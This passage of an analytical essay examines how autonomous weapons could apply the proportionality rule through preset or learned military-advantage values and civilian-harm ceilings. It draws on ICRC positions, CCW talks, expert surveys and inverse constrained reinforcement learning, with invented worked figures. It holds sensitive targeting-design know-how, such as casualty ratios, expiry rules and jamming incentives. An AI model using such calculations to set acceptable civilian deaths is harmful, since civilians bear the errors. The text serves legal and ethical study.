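The most direct remedy is an expiry time. Zając writes that a judgement about a target has an "expiry date" that depends on the target. A rail link that matters to enemy logistics will probably matter just as much a day later, while a building at the centre of the enemy's defence may lose its importance within an hour. The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons, which Schmitt and Thurnher cite, required measures to ensure that a weapon finished its attacks within the period its commander and operator intended, and otherwise stopped or asked for further human input.

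In the example, suppose the staff estimate a 10 per cent chance in each hour that the enemy's attack collapses. If t hours have passed since they last confirmed the value, the chance that it still holds is 0.9ᵗ. The expected advantage gives a ceiling of

$$\theta(t)=0.5\,\big[\,8\times 0.9^{t}+2\times(1-0.9^{t})\,\big]=1+3\times 0.9^{t}.$$

The ceiling starts at 4 and falls towards 1. An attack with a harm of 3 is allowed for about 3.8 hours, one with a harm of 2 for about 10.4 hours, and one with a harm of 1 indefinitely. A single expiry time for all attacks would therefore block some too early and allow others for too long.

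If the staff last confirmed the value at hour 3, just before the link failed, the ceiling at hour 8 is 2.77, and the weapon does not attack the second tank. It would have attacked if the expected harm had been 2.5. Averaging leaves some risk that the value is wrong, which reaches about one in three just before the 3.8 hours are up. A commander who wanted to be 90 per cent sure of the value would have to let it expire after one hour. The staff also have to estimate the hourly chance of a collapse, which may be no easier than estimating the advantage.

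Expiry also gives the enemy a reason to jam the link. After four hours without contact, the weapon can no longer attack a tank with enough civilians around it, so the enemy gains by keeping its tanks in villages. Using civilians as shields is illegal, but a designer should expect some opponents to do it.

Shorter missions leave less time for a value to become wrong, but they spend a larger share of their flying time in transit. Suppose the sector is 45 minutes from the launch site. A twelve-hour mission leaves 10.5 hours for searching, while a two-hour mission leaves half an hour. Covering the same search time with two-hour missions takes 21 flights. A commander has to make a new judgement before each flight, and that many approvals could easily become routine.

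Restricting the weapon to areas without civilians works better than shortening the mission. If expected harm h is zero, any positive advantage m satisfies the test h ≤ κm, so a mistake in m doesn't matter as long as the target offers some advantage. However, the weapon then can't operate near villages or cities, and the commander has to be sure that civilians won't enter the area during the mission.

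A conservative default rules out some lawful attacks even while the link is working. The designer can reduce this loss by using the default only when the link fails. The weapon would then have a ceiling of 4 until hour 3 and a ceiling of 1 afterwards, and would decide correctly about both tanks. But if the enemy attack did not collapse, friendly troops would suffer, because the weapon would spare the tanks attacking them whenever the expected harm was above 1.

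Recall is the only one of these remedies that responds to the change at the front, but an ordinary recall order needs a working link. A designer can instead have the weapon attack only while it keeps receiving confirmation and return when the confirmation stops. This design would have prevented the attack at hour 8, but it also lets the enemy disable every such weapon by jamming the link. Zając gives communications problems and the speed of fighting as the two main reasons to use autonomous weapons, so requiring constant confirmation removes much of their purpose. He suggests that if the link can carry only small amounts of data, the weapon could send its harm estimate and let the commander decide.

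For most missions, the best combination is probably a value that decreases with time, a low default after the link fails, and a fixed time at which the weapon stops all attacks. None of this helps if the link works but nobody sends the update. The software should therefore require staff to confirm the value even when it hasn't changed, and treat silence like a lost link.

### Is a value set in advance a judgement about this attack?

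The ICRC's October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, gives the main legal argument against relying on preset values. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out some technical tasks, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, which requires judging the particular context. However, the user of an autonomous weapon usually doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, when or where it will happen, or who will be nearby.

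Each time the weapon selects and engages a target, the ICRC counts it as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. The ICRC acknowledges that others define an attack differently. Under its definition, people must make the legal assessment before activation. The assessment must cover every strike the weapon might make anywhere in its area while it is active, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

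For a single preset ceiling, θ₀, this comes close to a worst-case test:

$$\theta_0\le\kappa\,\min_{s\in S} m(s,a).$$

S is the set of situations the commander could reasonably foresee during the mission. In a twelve-hour mission, the collapse of the enemy's attack is foreseeable, so the lowest advantage is 2 and the ceiling can be at most 1. If the mission lasts two hours and the commander has good reason to think the attack will go on that long, the ceiling can be 4. If a surrender is foreseeable, the ceiling has to be zero. The averaged ceiling θ(t) would fail this test, because it allows attacks that are excessive in one of the foreseeable situations.

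The ICRC follows the same reasoning in recommending limits on how long autonomous weapons operate, over what area and on what scale, and in recommending that users be able to supervise them and switch them off. It would let them attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It also says that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, since Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel an attack that turns out to be excessive. If a feasible alternative weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce the harm, the attacker may have to use it.

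Zając and the ICRC both have in mind attacks on military hardware in a limited area and for a limited time. They disagree about whether a value assigned to a whole class of targets can justify killing a civilian. The ICRC's recommendations would limit the weapon to situations where such values are unnecessary.

The lawyers whom Zając answers object more directly to values set in advance. Markus Wagner writes that nobody can determine beforehand the value of destroying a radar installation at a particular moment. Zając replies that this can't be true for every delay, because artillery shells and torpedoes also take time to reach their targets. The reply is sound for short delays, but it only weakly supports a value that stands for several days and applies to tanks nobody has yet seen. A shell is in the air for a minute or two, and its crew has already chosen the target. For unseen tanks, Zając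 has to rely on his claim that destroying a working tank is almost always worth something.

Louise Doswald-Beck, who co-edited the ICRC's study of customary law, says it is impossible to state that a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that nobody can defend an exact figure such as 241. He thinks reasonable people would nevertheless agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is excessive in most cases, and that killing one usually isn't. This agreement is enough to justify setting the tank's value near the bottom of that range, but it gives little guidance on whether 5 or 15 deaths would be acceptable. A commander who needs those numbers still has to judge the particular attack.

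Daniele Amoroso worries that assigning numerical values reduces proportionality to arithmetic and ignores differences between the civilians and objects at risk. He would give some groups, such as children, more weight. Zając rejects this because he fears that ranking civilians would make some of them seem acceptable targets. Zając agrees that different kinds of civilian objects need different values, but thinks staff with maps and good intelligence can assign them better than a tank crew.

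During the fighting, a pilot who wants a strike to go ahead may lower the harm estimate to get it under the limit. Software that applies values set in advance avoids this problem, but the officers who write those values can also be biased. Zając cites the legal philosopher Adil Haque, who finds that commanders tend to overestimate the military advantage of the moves they prefer. Unlike a pilot's bias in a single strike, bias in the preset values affects every strike that uses them.

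### Who answers for a wrong value

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the people who launch the weapon, program it or revise its criteria remotely remain fully responsible for complying with the proportionality rule. Someone who sends a weapon into a city with munitions too imprecise for use there breaks the rule, even if the software works as designed. They add that a commander's decision does not relieve others involved in an attack of their own responsibility.

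This leaves open how to divide the blame when several people contributed to a value. In the example, suppose a staff officer writes 8 for a tank, although the reports the officer had support only 2. The commander has no reason to doubt the figure and launches the weapon. The officer judged unreasonably, but the commander may have acted reasonably on the information available. If the officer's figure was right but the commander used it in another sector or after it expired, the commander is at fault. If both did their jobs but the weapon had no safe response to a lost link, the people who designed and approved it may bear more of the responsibility.

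Often none of them will be criminally liable, because the war crime requires the attacker to know that the harm would be clearly excessive, and an honest mistake in a table rules out that knowledge. The state's responsibility is broader. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The state's liability therefore doesn't depend on which of its officers wrote the number. A contractor's engineer who wrote the table may not belong to the armed forces, but the officers who adopted it do.

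An investigator can separate these cases only if the weapon's log is detailed enough. Otherwise, each person involved can plausibly blame another. For every value, the log should record who wrote it, when, for which sector, what information it was based on, and when it expires. The log should also record m and κ separately, and every confirmation or update that the weapon received.

### The Geneva talks

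States have met in Geneva for more than a decade to discuss rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the treaty's members told a group of government experts in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

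The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to the international law blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and that it restricts systems that cannot comply. A commander who sets a harm ceiling before launch has exercised some judgement, so this wording alone doesn't settle whether that is enough or whether someone has to judge each strike.

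Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Dropping traceability matters most here, because a requirement to trace a weapon's decisions could have obliged states to log who wrote a value and when.

The treaty's review conference met in November 2026. The Turkish news site Anews reports that the conference gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. They are to continue developing an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and to recommend its legal form in 2028. The instrument could become a binding protocol to the treaty, but the conference did not decide whether it will.

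Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, according to Anews. In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for such negotiations. But the Geneva treaty's members decide by consensus, so a few states can block what most want, and the United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules.

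Existing law applies in the meantime. A state that wants to use preset values has to decide in its own weapons review how high they may be, how long they may stay in effect, and what the weapon does when they expire.

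## Advantage values learned from human judgements

Commanders can't write down a value for every situation a weapon might meet. An engineer could instead train a model on a sample of human judgements and use it to estimate values for new cases. The engineer could ask people how much military advantage various outcomes would bring, which gives the model examples of m(s,a), or collect real decisions to attack or hold fire and infer the harm ceiling, θ(s,a), that would explain them. Both methods need judgements consistent enough to copy, and experiments with officers and lawyers cast doubt on whether such judgements exist. The figures in the worked examples are again invented.

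### Scoring predicted outcomes

Zurek and colleagues outline the first method. The engineer collects possible results of attacks, and human annotators give each one a numerical score for the military advantage it brings. A regression model learns to predict the score from the description of the result, so it can also score results that nobody has labelled. During a mission, the software drops very unlikely results before it takes the probability-weighted average described earlier.

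Suppose three officers score the possible results of a strike on a radar.

| Result | Probability | Officer 1 | Officer 2 | Officer 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar destroyed | 0.6 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Radar out of action for a day | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Miss | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that has learned the average scores estimates the advantage as 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.7. With κ = 0.5, the harm ceiling is 2.85. The ceiling would be 2.1 using only officer 2's scores and 3.6 using only officer 3's.

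Dropping unlikely results is risky because the same step applies to harm. If a strike has a 1 per cent chance of setting off a hidden ammunition store and killing 300 people, that result adds 3 deaths to the expected harm, but a cut-off of 2 per cent removes it.

The annotators also need to know the commander's plan. In the earlier example of a command post in a city, disabling the post was worth 8 before an assault and 2 otherwise. If the description doesn't mention the plan, each annotator has to imagine one. If half of them imagine an assault, the average score is 5, which is wrong under both plans. Hiring more annotators would make the model's estimate more precise, but the estimate would still be close to 5.

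A ratio limit also requires the same scale of advantage throughout, but next year's annotators may score the same advantage twice as high. The engineer can correct for this by including a few reference cases in every batch and rescaling the scores so that those cases keep their values. A ratio limit requires more than a ranking, so the engineer cannot replace the scores by just asking annotators which of two results is better.

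Zurek and colleagues suggest collecting the labels with a system similar to one for online democratic deliberation. They leave experiments on this step to future work. They also leave open whether a weapon is under human control if people influence its decisions only by labelling its training data.

This method keeps m and κ separate, so a reviewer can look up the score for a destroyed radar, ask the officers why they chose it, and question κ independently.

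### Inferring the limit from decisions

Officers may weigh harm differently when they have to approve a real strike, so an engineer might prefer to learn from their actual decisions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain people's behaviour. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* usually takes the reward as known and infers the limit, on the assumption that people who pass up a reward they could easily have collected were probably obeying one.

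Scobee and Sastry (2020) developed this approach in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021) extended it to neural networks in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In the neural-network version, a function ζ(s,a) between 0 and 1 represents how permissible each action is. The method assumes that the probability of a mission τ, meaning its whole sequence of states and actions, follows

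$$P(\tau)\ \propto\ e^{\,r(\tau)}\prod_t \zeta(s_t,a_t),$$

where r(τ) is the mission's total reward. People are therefore more likely to carry out missions with a high reward, but very unlikely to carry out any mission that includes a forbidden action. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Start with ζ close to 1, so that almost everything is permitted.
2. Train a policy to collect reward under the current ζ.
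3. Compare the policy's missions with the recorded ones. Lower ζ for actions that the policy takes more often than people did, and raise it for actions that people took more often.
4. Repeat until the two sets of missions look alike.

The third step follows the gradient of the log-likelihood of the records,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\zeta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\zeta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

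The algorithm also includes a penalty for restrictions. Without it, the algorithm could explain the records by forbidding everything that nobody happened to do.

Suppose a commander has faced the four-attack mission many times and has always attacked B and C but never A or D. With advantage as the reward and every attack permitted, the policy attacks A in 73 per cent of missions, D in 98 per cent, and B and C in nearly all. Because the records contain no attacks on A or D, ζ falls for those two until the policy almost never attacks them.

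The result is useful only if it extends to new targets, so ζ has to depend on features of the attack. Those features must include information about advantage as well as harm, because A and B have the same harm and the commander attacked only B. But the algorithm requires a known reward, and here the reward is the military advantage that the designer was trying to find.

The designer could supply rough advantage values from a table, but any mistakes in the table would distort the inferred limit on harm. Suppose the table gives a tank a value of 4, but the commander left it alone because the crew had visibly abandoned it. The algorithm would infer that the limit was strict. The designer could instead learn θ directly from descriptions of the targets and the situation. If those descriptions include the context, the limit can vary with it, much as human corrections in *BEE* (2026) gave the robots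 a different multiplier in each state.

Commanders also refuse strikes for reasons unrelated to proportionality, such as low fuel or bad weather. Political reasons are harder to spot. The casualty value of zero that McDonell reported for Afghanistan reflected relations with the Afghan government. A model trained on decisions under that policy would learn a ceiling of zero, as if no target in Afghanistan had any military value.

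### What decisions can and cannot reveal

Suppose a commander approved a strike on a tank with an expected harm of 2 and refused one on the same kind of tank, in the same situation, with an expected harm of 6. If the commander is consistent and was considering only proportionality, the ceiling on acceptable harm is at least 2 and below 6. Asking about a harm of 4 would halve this range, and four more questions, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, would narrow it to a width of 0.125.

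No number of such questions can separate advantage from the ratio limit. Each row of the table explains the two decisions equally well.

| Advantage m | Ratio limit κ | Ceiling κm | Harm of 2 | Harm of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | approved | refused |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 | approved | refused |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 | approved | refused |

In general, for any positive number c,

$$h\le\kappa m\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h\le\frac{\kappa}{c}\,(c\,m).$$

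The commander's decisions depend only on h and κm, so doubling every advantage m and halving κ leaves every decision unchanged. The data can therefore determine the product κm, but not m or κ separately. Allowing for random mistakes by the commander doesn't separate them if the chance of approval also depends only on h and κm.

The weapon would behave the same way under all three rows, but the difference matters to a reviewer. Better intelligence could correct staff who exaggerate the value of tanks, but it won't help if they misapply the law by accepting too many deaths for a given advantage, even though the decisions look the same in both cases.

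We can learn a little more from choices between targets. Suppose there are no civilians nearby, and a commander with one missile is indifferent between certainly destroying a tank and having a 50 per cent chance of destroying a radar. The radar is then worth twice as much as the tank. If the commander's harm ceilings are 4 for the tank and 16 for the radar, the commander accepts twice as much harm per unit of advantage for radars, and a reviewer could ask why. But doubling both advantages would leave the choice between targets unchanged too, so the overall level of κ remains unknown.

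### Records with missing decisions

Many records contain only approved strikes. If a commander approved strikes on tanks with expected harms of 1, 2 and 4, the ceiling is at least 4 but could be 400. A cautious engineer would choose 4, the lowest ceiling that fits. One mistaken approval of a strike with a harm of 15 would then raise the ceiling to 15. If the records also showed that the commander had refused a strike with a harm of 6, the engineer would at least notice the contradiction.

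Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can work without recorded refusals, because it compares what people did with what they could have done. But someone has to reconstruct the options they had. If the simulation includes a tank the commander never saw, the algorithm will treat the commander's failure to attack it as evidence of a restriction.

The record also omits strikes that planners dropped before seeking approval, and the original versions of strikes they changed. If planners switched to a smaller bomb to win approval, the record shows only the reduced harm. If officers were working under a fixed limit, the model may learn the limit instead of their judgement. For example, a model trained on strikes approved under the reported Israeli order of October 2023 might learn a ceiling of about 20 civilians for many kinds of target, whatever their military value.

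The records must also contain the harm that officers expected, because the proportionality rule depends on expected harm. Suppose a commander approved a strike expecting one death, but it killed 12 people. Training the model on the actual deaths will teach it that the commander accepts 12 deaths.

Armed forces keep most of these records secret, so outside researchers can't check whether the sample is complete or whether another country's commanders would have made the same decisions. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can show every participant the same case and record refusals too, but the cases are hypothetical and the decisions have no real consequences.

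### Do experts agree on a ceiling?

In *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) reported an experiment with 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read about an attack on an enemy's main headquarters and another on a relatively small air base. The descriptions made clear that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage.

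Participants who considered the target legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only with no civilian deaths, with almost any number of civilian deaths, or with deaths up to a maximum they had to state. They could also say they were unable to give a reasoned answer. The academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did. The table shows the maximum number of deaths stated by those who gave one.

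| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Air base: median | Air base: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these officers would accept at most 30 deaths, and another quarter would accept 200 or more. Among both academics and officers, the 75th percentile was between 5 and 10 times the 25th. Statman and colleagues considered a group's answers reasonably reliable if the gap between these percentiles, divided by the median, was at most 1. When they divided the experts by nationality, no group met this standard for either target. For the headquarters, the ratio was 1.15 among non-American academics and 5.43 among American officers. The cut-off of 1 is a practical choice, but most engineers would be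 uneasy about training data that varied this much.

The academics' discipline and the officers' combat experience made no real difference to their answers, but nationality did. Americans tended to accept more deaths and to disagree more among themselves. The middle half of the American officers' answers for the headquarters spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israeli officers.

On average, academics and officers accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the proportionality rule would suggest. The public showed no statistically significant difference. The officers' result is less convincing because their median was 50 for both targets, so a minority of officers could have raised the average ratio.

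The researchers also tested whether irrelevant details influenced the answers. Some participants first judged an attack that would kill 30 civilians, and this number affected the later answers of the academics and the public. The order of the two targets also affected the academics' answers. The researchers found no such effects among the officers, although a sample of this size could miss small ones.

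The journal version, *Unreliable Protection* (2020), concludes that the experts understood the principle in the abstract but did not reach reasonable agreement when they applied it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, quoted in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, described a coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths, as κ does, and said that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

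However, the experiment doesn't quite establish that people disagree about κ, because each participant stated only a ceiling, the product κm. The description "main headquarters" omits much of what the experts in Quebec wanted to know about a commander or a command post, so the participants may have imagined targets of very different value. In a response published with the 2019 report, the legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes the disagreement partly to different estimates of advantage, but also to the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions.

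The existing answers could partly separate these explanations. If each participant used the same κ for both targets, dividing their headquarters answer by their air base answer cancels κ and leaves the relative advantage of the two targets. If this ratio varied widely between participants, they must have disagreed about advantage. If most participants had similar ratios but very different ceilings, they would have disagreed about κ or the general importance of military targets. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with much fuller descriptions and see whether the answers move closer together.

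### Facts and political views

Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, studied what influences such judgements. In June and July 2013 they asked 331 Israeli legal experts, about half of them master's students in law, to judge a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. Each participant read one of 16 versions, which paired one of four descriptions of the goal with one of four descriptions of the harm to people's rights. The table shows how much each change in the descriptions affected the probability that a participant would judge the plan proportional.

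| Change to the plan | Effect in percentage points | Statistically significant at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| It prevents an attack instead of punishing one | +20.0 | yes |
| The attack it prevents would be more severe | −1.2 | no |
| The targets are more senior | +7.6 | no |
| Arresting the suspects is not feasible | +13.6 | no |
| Their car is outside the city, with fewer bystanders at risk | +23.7 | yes |
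| They are on a motorcycle instead of in a car | +1.9 | no |

The lawyers' judgements changed with the risk to bystanders but hardly changed with the severity of the attack that the plan would prevent. A model trained on these judgements would learn to assign almost the same value to preventing a severe attack as to preventing a milder one. The researchers warn that the wording or the sample size may explain why severity had so little effect.

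Political views had a larger effect. After adjusting for the other factors, the researchers found that a participant with hawkish views on the Arab-Israeli conflict had a 90.9 per cent chance of judging a plan proportional. The figure was 78.1 per cent for participants in the political centre and 52.1 per cent for doves. The odds of judging a plan proportional were thus about nine times as high for a hawk as for a dove.

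However, the researchers found no sign that hawks and doves responded differently to the facts. Moving the car out of the city made both groups more willing to approve the plan, but their initial levels of approval differed. The two groups might agree on how facts change m and h but disagree about κ, or they might disagree about the value of killing terrorists in general. Yes-or-no answers can't distinguish these explanations.

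An engineer could use this pattern by giving each annotator a separate baseline and learning the effects of the facts from all the annotators' answers. The weapon would still need one baseline, and the engineer couldn't use statistics to decide whether it should be a hawk's or a dove's. Pooling the answers without separate baselines would leave that choice to whoever recruits the annotators. At the rates above, a panel with equal numbers of hawks and doves would approve the average plan 71.5 per cent of the time, while a panel with nine hawks for every dove would approve it 87 per cent of the time.

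The experiment covered one country and one military practice, and the harm included killing suspects without trial as well as endangering bystanders. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence about a strike on a tank, but they are a good reason to record who the annotators are.

### Whose judgements should count?

The legal standard of a reasonable commander suggests that the judgements should come from people with military training. It doesn't settle which country they should come from or whether the attacking army should choose them. Officers know more than most academics about a target's military value, but they also have an interest in being free to attack.

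Court decisions would be a more independent source, but there are too few. Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar who responded to the 2019 report, writes that international criminal courts have never convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. In the few convictions for disproportionate attacks, the attackers had also failed to take proper precautions. Kremnitzer suggests holding mock trials of different scenarios with experienced commanders, prosecutors, public defenders and judges. Their decisions could also serve as training data, and their written reasons would help a reviewer separate m from κ.

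Kremnitzer also proposes a test for bias: the people judging an attack should ask how many deaths among their own civilians they would accept if the enemy gained a similar advantage. An engineer could show some annotators the original case and others the same case with the two sides reversed. If annotators permit less harm when the victims are their compatriots, the original scores are probably too generous.

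Cohen's main objection would apply even if the annotators agreed. He thinks the proportionality rule protects civilians mainly by requiring attackers to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. A model trained to reproduce the number of deaths annotators would accept learns none of this. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up to the experiment, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance, and suggests viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on a person's character. Fitting a model to good decisions doesn't give it the character that may have led to them.

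### Averaging the experts

A model usually combines conflicting judgements by ordinary regression, which learns their mean because it minimises squared error. In the experiment by Statman and colleagues, a few enormous answers raised the officers' mean for the headquarters to 11,448 deaths, although the median was 50. Their mean for the air base was 30,888. A weapon that used these means would permit far more deaths than most of the officers would, and more for the small air base than for the headquarters.

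The median is much less sensitive to extreme answers, but about half of the people who gave a number would consider an attack just below it excessive. The lower quartile is more cautious. For the officers, it was 30 deaths for the headquarters and 20 for the air base, and about three-quarters of those who gave a number would accept attacks up to these levels. Using the lower quartile fits the ICRC commentary's view that civilians' interests should prevail in cases of hesitation. The designer also has to decide what to do with people who answered "no deaths" or "almost any number", since leaving them out changes the group.

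These numbers do not necessarily match the judgement of a reasonable commander, because a survey measures what people think, and a whole group can be too permissive or too strict. The law also lets reasonable commanders differ, so there may be no single answer for the average to approximate. In response to the findings, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggest that states generally hold back in doubtful cases, except perhaps when they face a threat to their existence. A designer could use the spread of the annotators' answers to set the two limits described earlier, between which the weapon refers the case to a person.

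Averaging advantage and κ separately creates another problem. Suppose three commanders judge an attack with an expected harm of 4.

| Commander | Advantage m | Ratio limit κ | Ceiling κm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | approve |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | refuse |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | refuse |
| Median of each column | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | refuse |

A model that learns the median ceiling has a limit of 2 and refuses the attack. A model that learns the median advantage and the median κ multiplies 10 by 0.5 to get a limit of 5. It approves the attack, although two of the three commanders would refuse it. A designer who scores outcomes to keep m and κ visible should also check the combined model against the annotators' decisions on whole attacks.

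### Language models as annotators

An army could use a language model instead of officers to score the outcomes. This would be cheaper, and the model could label thousands of cases in a day. But military manuals mostly give examples of clearly lawful and clearly excessive attacks, so text about the law offers little guidance on the cases in between.

Agreement among answers is a poor test of a language model. If a developer asks the same model about the headquarters a hundred times and gets a number close to 60 each time, the answers easily meet Statman and colleagues' standard for reliability, even though they only repeat one model's answer. Different models may also agree because their developers trained them on similar text.

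The other two tests from the experiment are more useful. A reviewer could present both targets in eight versions, varying their order, whether the irrelevant number 30 appears, and whether the attacks are past or future. The permitted harm should differ between the targets, but each target's should stay the same across all eight versions. The reviewer could then change relevant facts, such as how severe an attack the strike would prevent, and check that the advantage score moves in the right direction. Swapping the names of the two armies would test for political bias.

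The reviewer should write new scenarios for this, because the model's training data may include the published ones. Comparing the model's answers with human answers is also worthwhile, but the result depends on which people are used. For example, an answer of 400 deaths for the headquarters lies within the middle half of the academics' answers but is twice the upper limit of the officers'.

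## Errors in the advantage estimate and how to test for them

Some advantage values will be wrong, whether commanders write them down or a model learns them. Under a ratio limit, an estimate of military advantage that is 30 per cent too high makes the harm ceiling 30 per cent too high as well. The weapon will act on more of these overestimates when it can choose among many attacks, and on still more when its behaviour can change the estimate.

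From here on, m̂ is the advantage estimate and m is the "true" advantage, meaning the advantage a reasonable commander would anticipate from the same information, not what the attack later achieves. The figures in the worked examples are again invented.

### What the law requires when advantage is uncertain

The proportionality rule doesn't require certainty about advantage. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) multiply the value of the effect the attacker wants by the probability of achieving it. That probability is a product of the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the attack destroys it, and the strength of the link between its destruction and the wanted effect.

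Suppose an attacker wants to disrupt an insurgent group by killing its commander, and the disruption is worth 20. The attacker is 80 per cent sure that the commander is in a certain building, a strike would have a 75 per cent chance of killing him if he is there, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the group could not quickly replace him. The advantage is then 20 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 6. If each of the three probabilities is 10 per cent too high, the estimate is 33 per cent too high.

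Schmitt and Schauss describe their formulas as a way of thinking about uncertainty and warn against applying them mechanically.

Speculative gains don't count at all, but experts disagree about gains that are only uncertain. Schmitt and Schauss discount the advantage gradually as it becomes less likely, while the Harvard manual on air and missile warfare sets a threshold of "more likely than not". The strike on the insurgent commander has a 0.3 overall chance of success. With κ = 0.5, its harm ceiling is 3 under the gradual discount and zero if the designer applies the Harvard threshold to that overall chance.

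Whether the target is military at all is a separate question. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I presumes in case of doubt that a person is a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss would accept more doubt for a more valuable target, so in software built on their approach, an inflated advantage estimate would loosen the identification check as well as the harm ceiling. Adil Haque's approach, which they discuss, would limit how far the identification check could loosen, because it requires a minimum level of certainty however valuable the target is.

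As with expected harm, a reasonable mistake about advantage does not by itself make an attack unlawful.

### Why the weapon chooses overestimates

An attack with an expected harm of 3 and a true advantage of 5 is excessive when κ = 0.5, because the correct ceiling is 2.5. Suppose the advantage estimate is equally likely to be 30 per cent too high or too low. Half the time the estimate is 6.5, which gives a ceiling of 3.25, and the software allows the excessive attack. The other half of the time the estimate is 3.5, which gives a ceiling of 1.75, and the software blocks it.

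Now suppose the weapon can carry out the attack in five ways, for example from different directions, all with the same harm and true advantage. If the model's errors are independent, the chance that all five score too low to pass is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, so at least one passes about 97 per cent of the time. The model has no overall bias, since its scores average 5, but the highest of the five averages 6.4.

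More options make a wrong approval more likely only if the errors differ between them. If the model overvalues every attack on this kind of tank in the same way, all five variants pass or fail together, and the chance of a wrong approval stays at 50 per cent.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses an example with three possible outputs to show that a score can be informative on average and still mislead an optimiser. A system produces two ordinary outputs 49 per cent of the time each and a rare one 2 per cent of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the system's usual behaviour, higher scores go with higher quality. But a system that maximises the score always produces the rare output, which is the worst of the three.

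*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured this effect, called *reward overoptimisation*, in language models. A small model generated up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem, and a second model picked the answer it scored highest. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose to 79.3 per cent and then fell to 71.5 per cent. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent.

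How much search an estimate can support depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the scoring model and K measures how far optimisation has moved the system from its original behaviour. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation brings no more improvement and may do damage. When a system picks the best of N options, K is close to log N, so the number of options worth searching can grow at most about in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. If this carries over to weapons, an army with a few hundred relevant judgements should not let a planner choose among 10,000 attacks.

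The closest evidence about limits, as opposed to rewards, comes from industrial design. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, trained models to predict whether a chemical plant would produce enough output, then used an optimiser to find the cheapest settings predicted to meet that requirement. They added a safety margin that covered the model's error for about 90 per cent of random settings. In the worst run, it covered the error for only 17 per cent of the settings the optimiser chose. In almost every run, the margin covered the error more often for random settings equally close to the limit, which suggests that most of the loss in coverage came from the optimiser's choice. In a similar test on a water network, the margin lowered the share of designs that broke the true limit only from 50.7 to 48.5 per cent.

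Cost estimates in constrained MDPs have the same problem. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated and actual costs under two standard training methods and found the estimates consistently too low. An agent that tries to reduce a noisy cost estimate favors actions whose cost is underestimated. Under a ratio limit the cost is h − κm, so overestimating the advantage means underestimating the cost.

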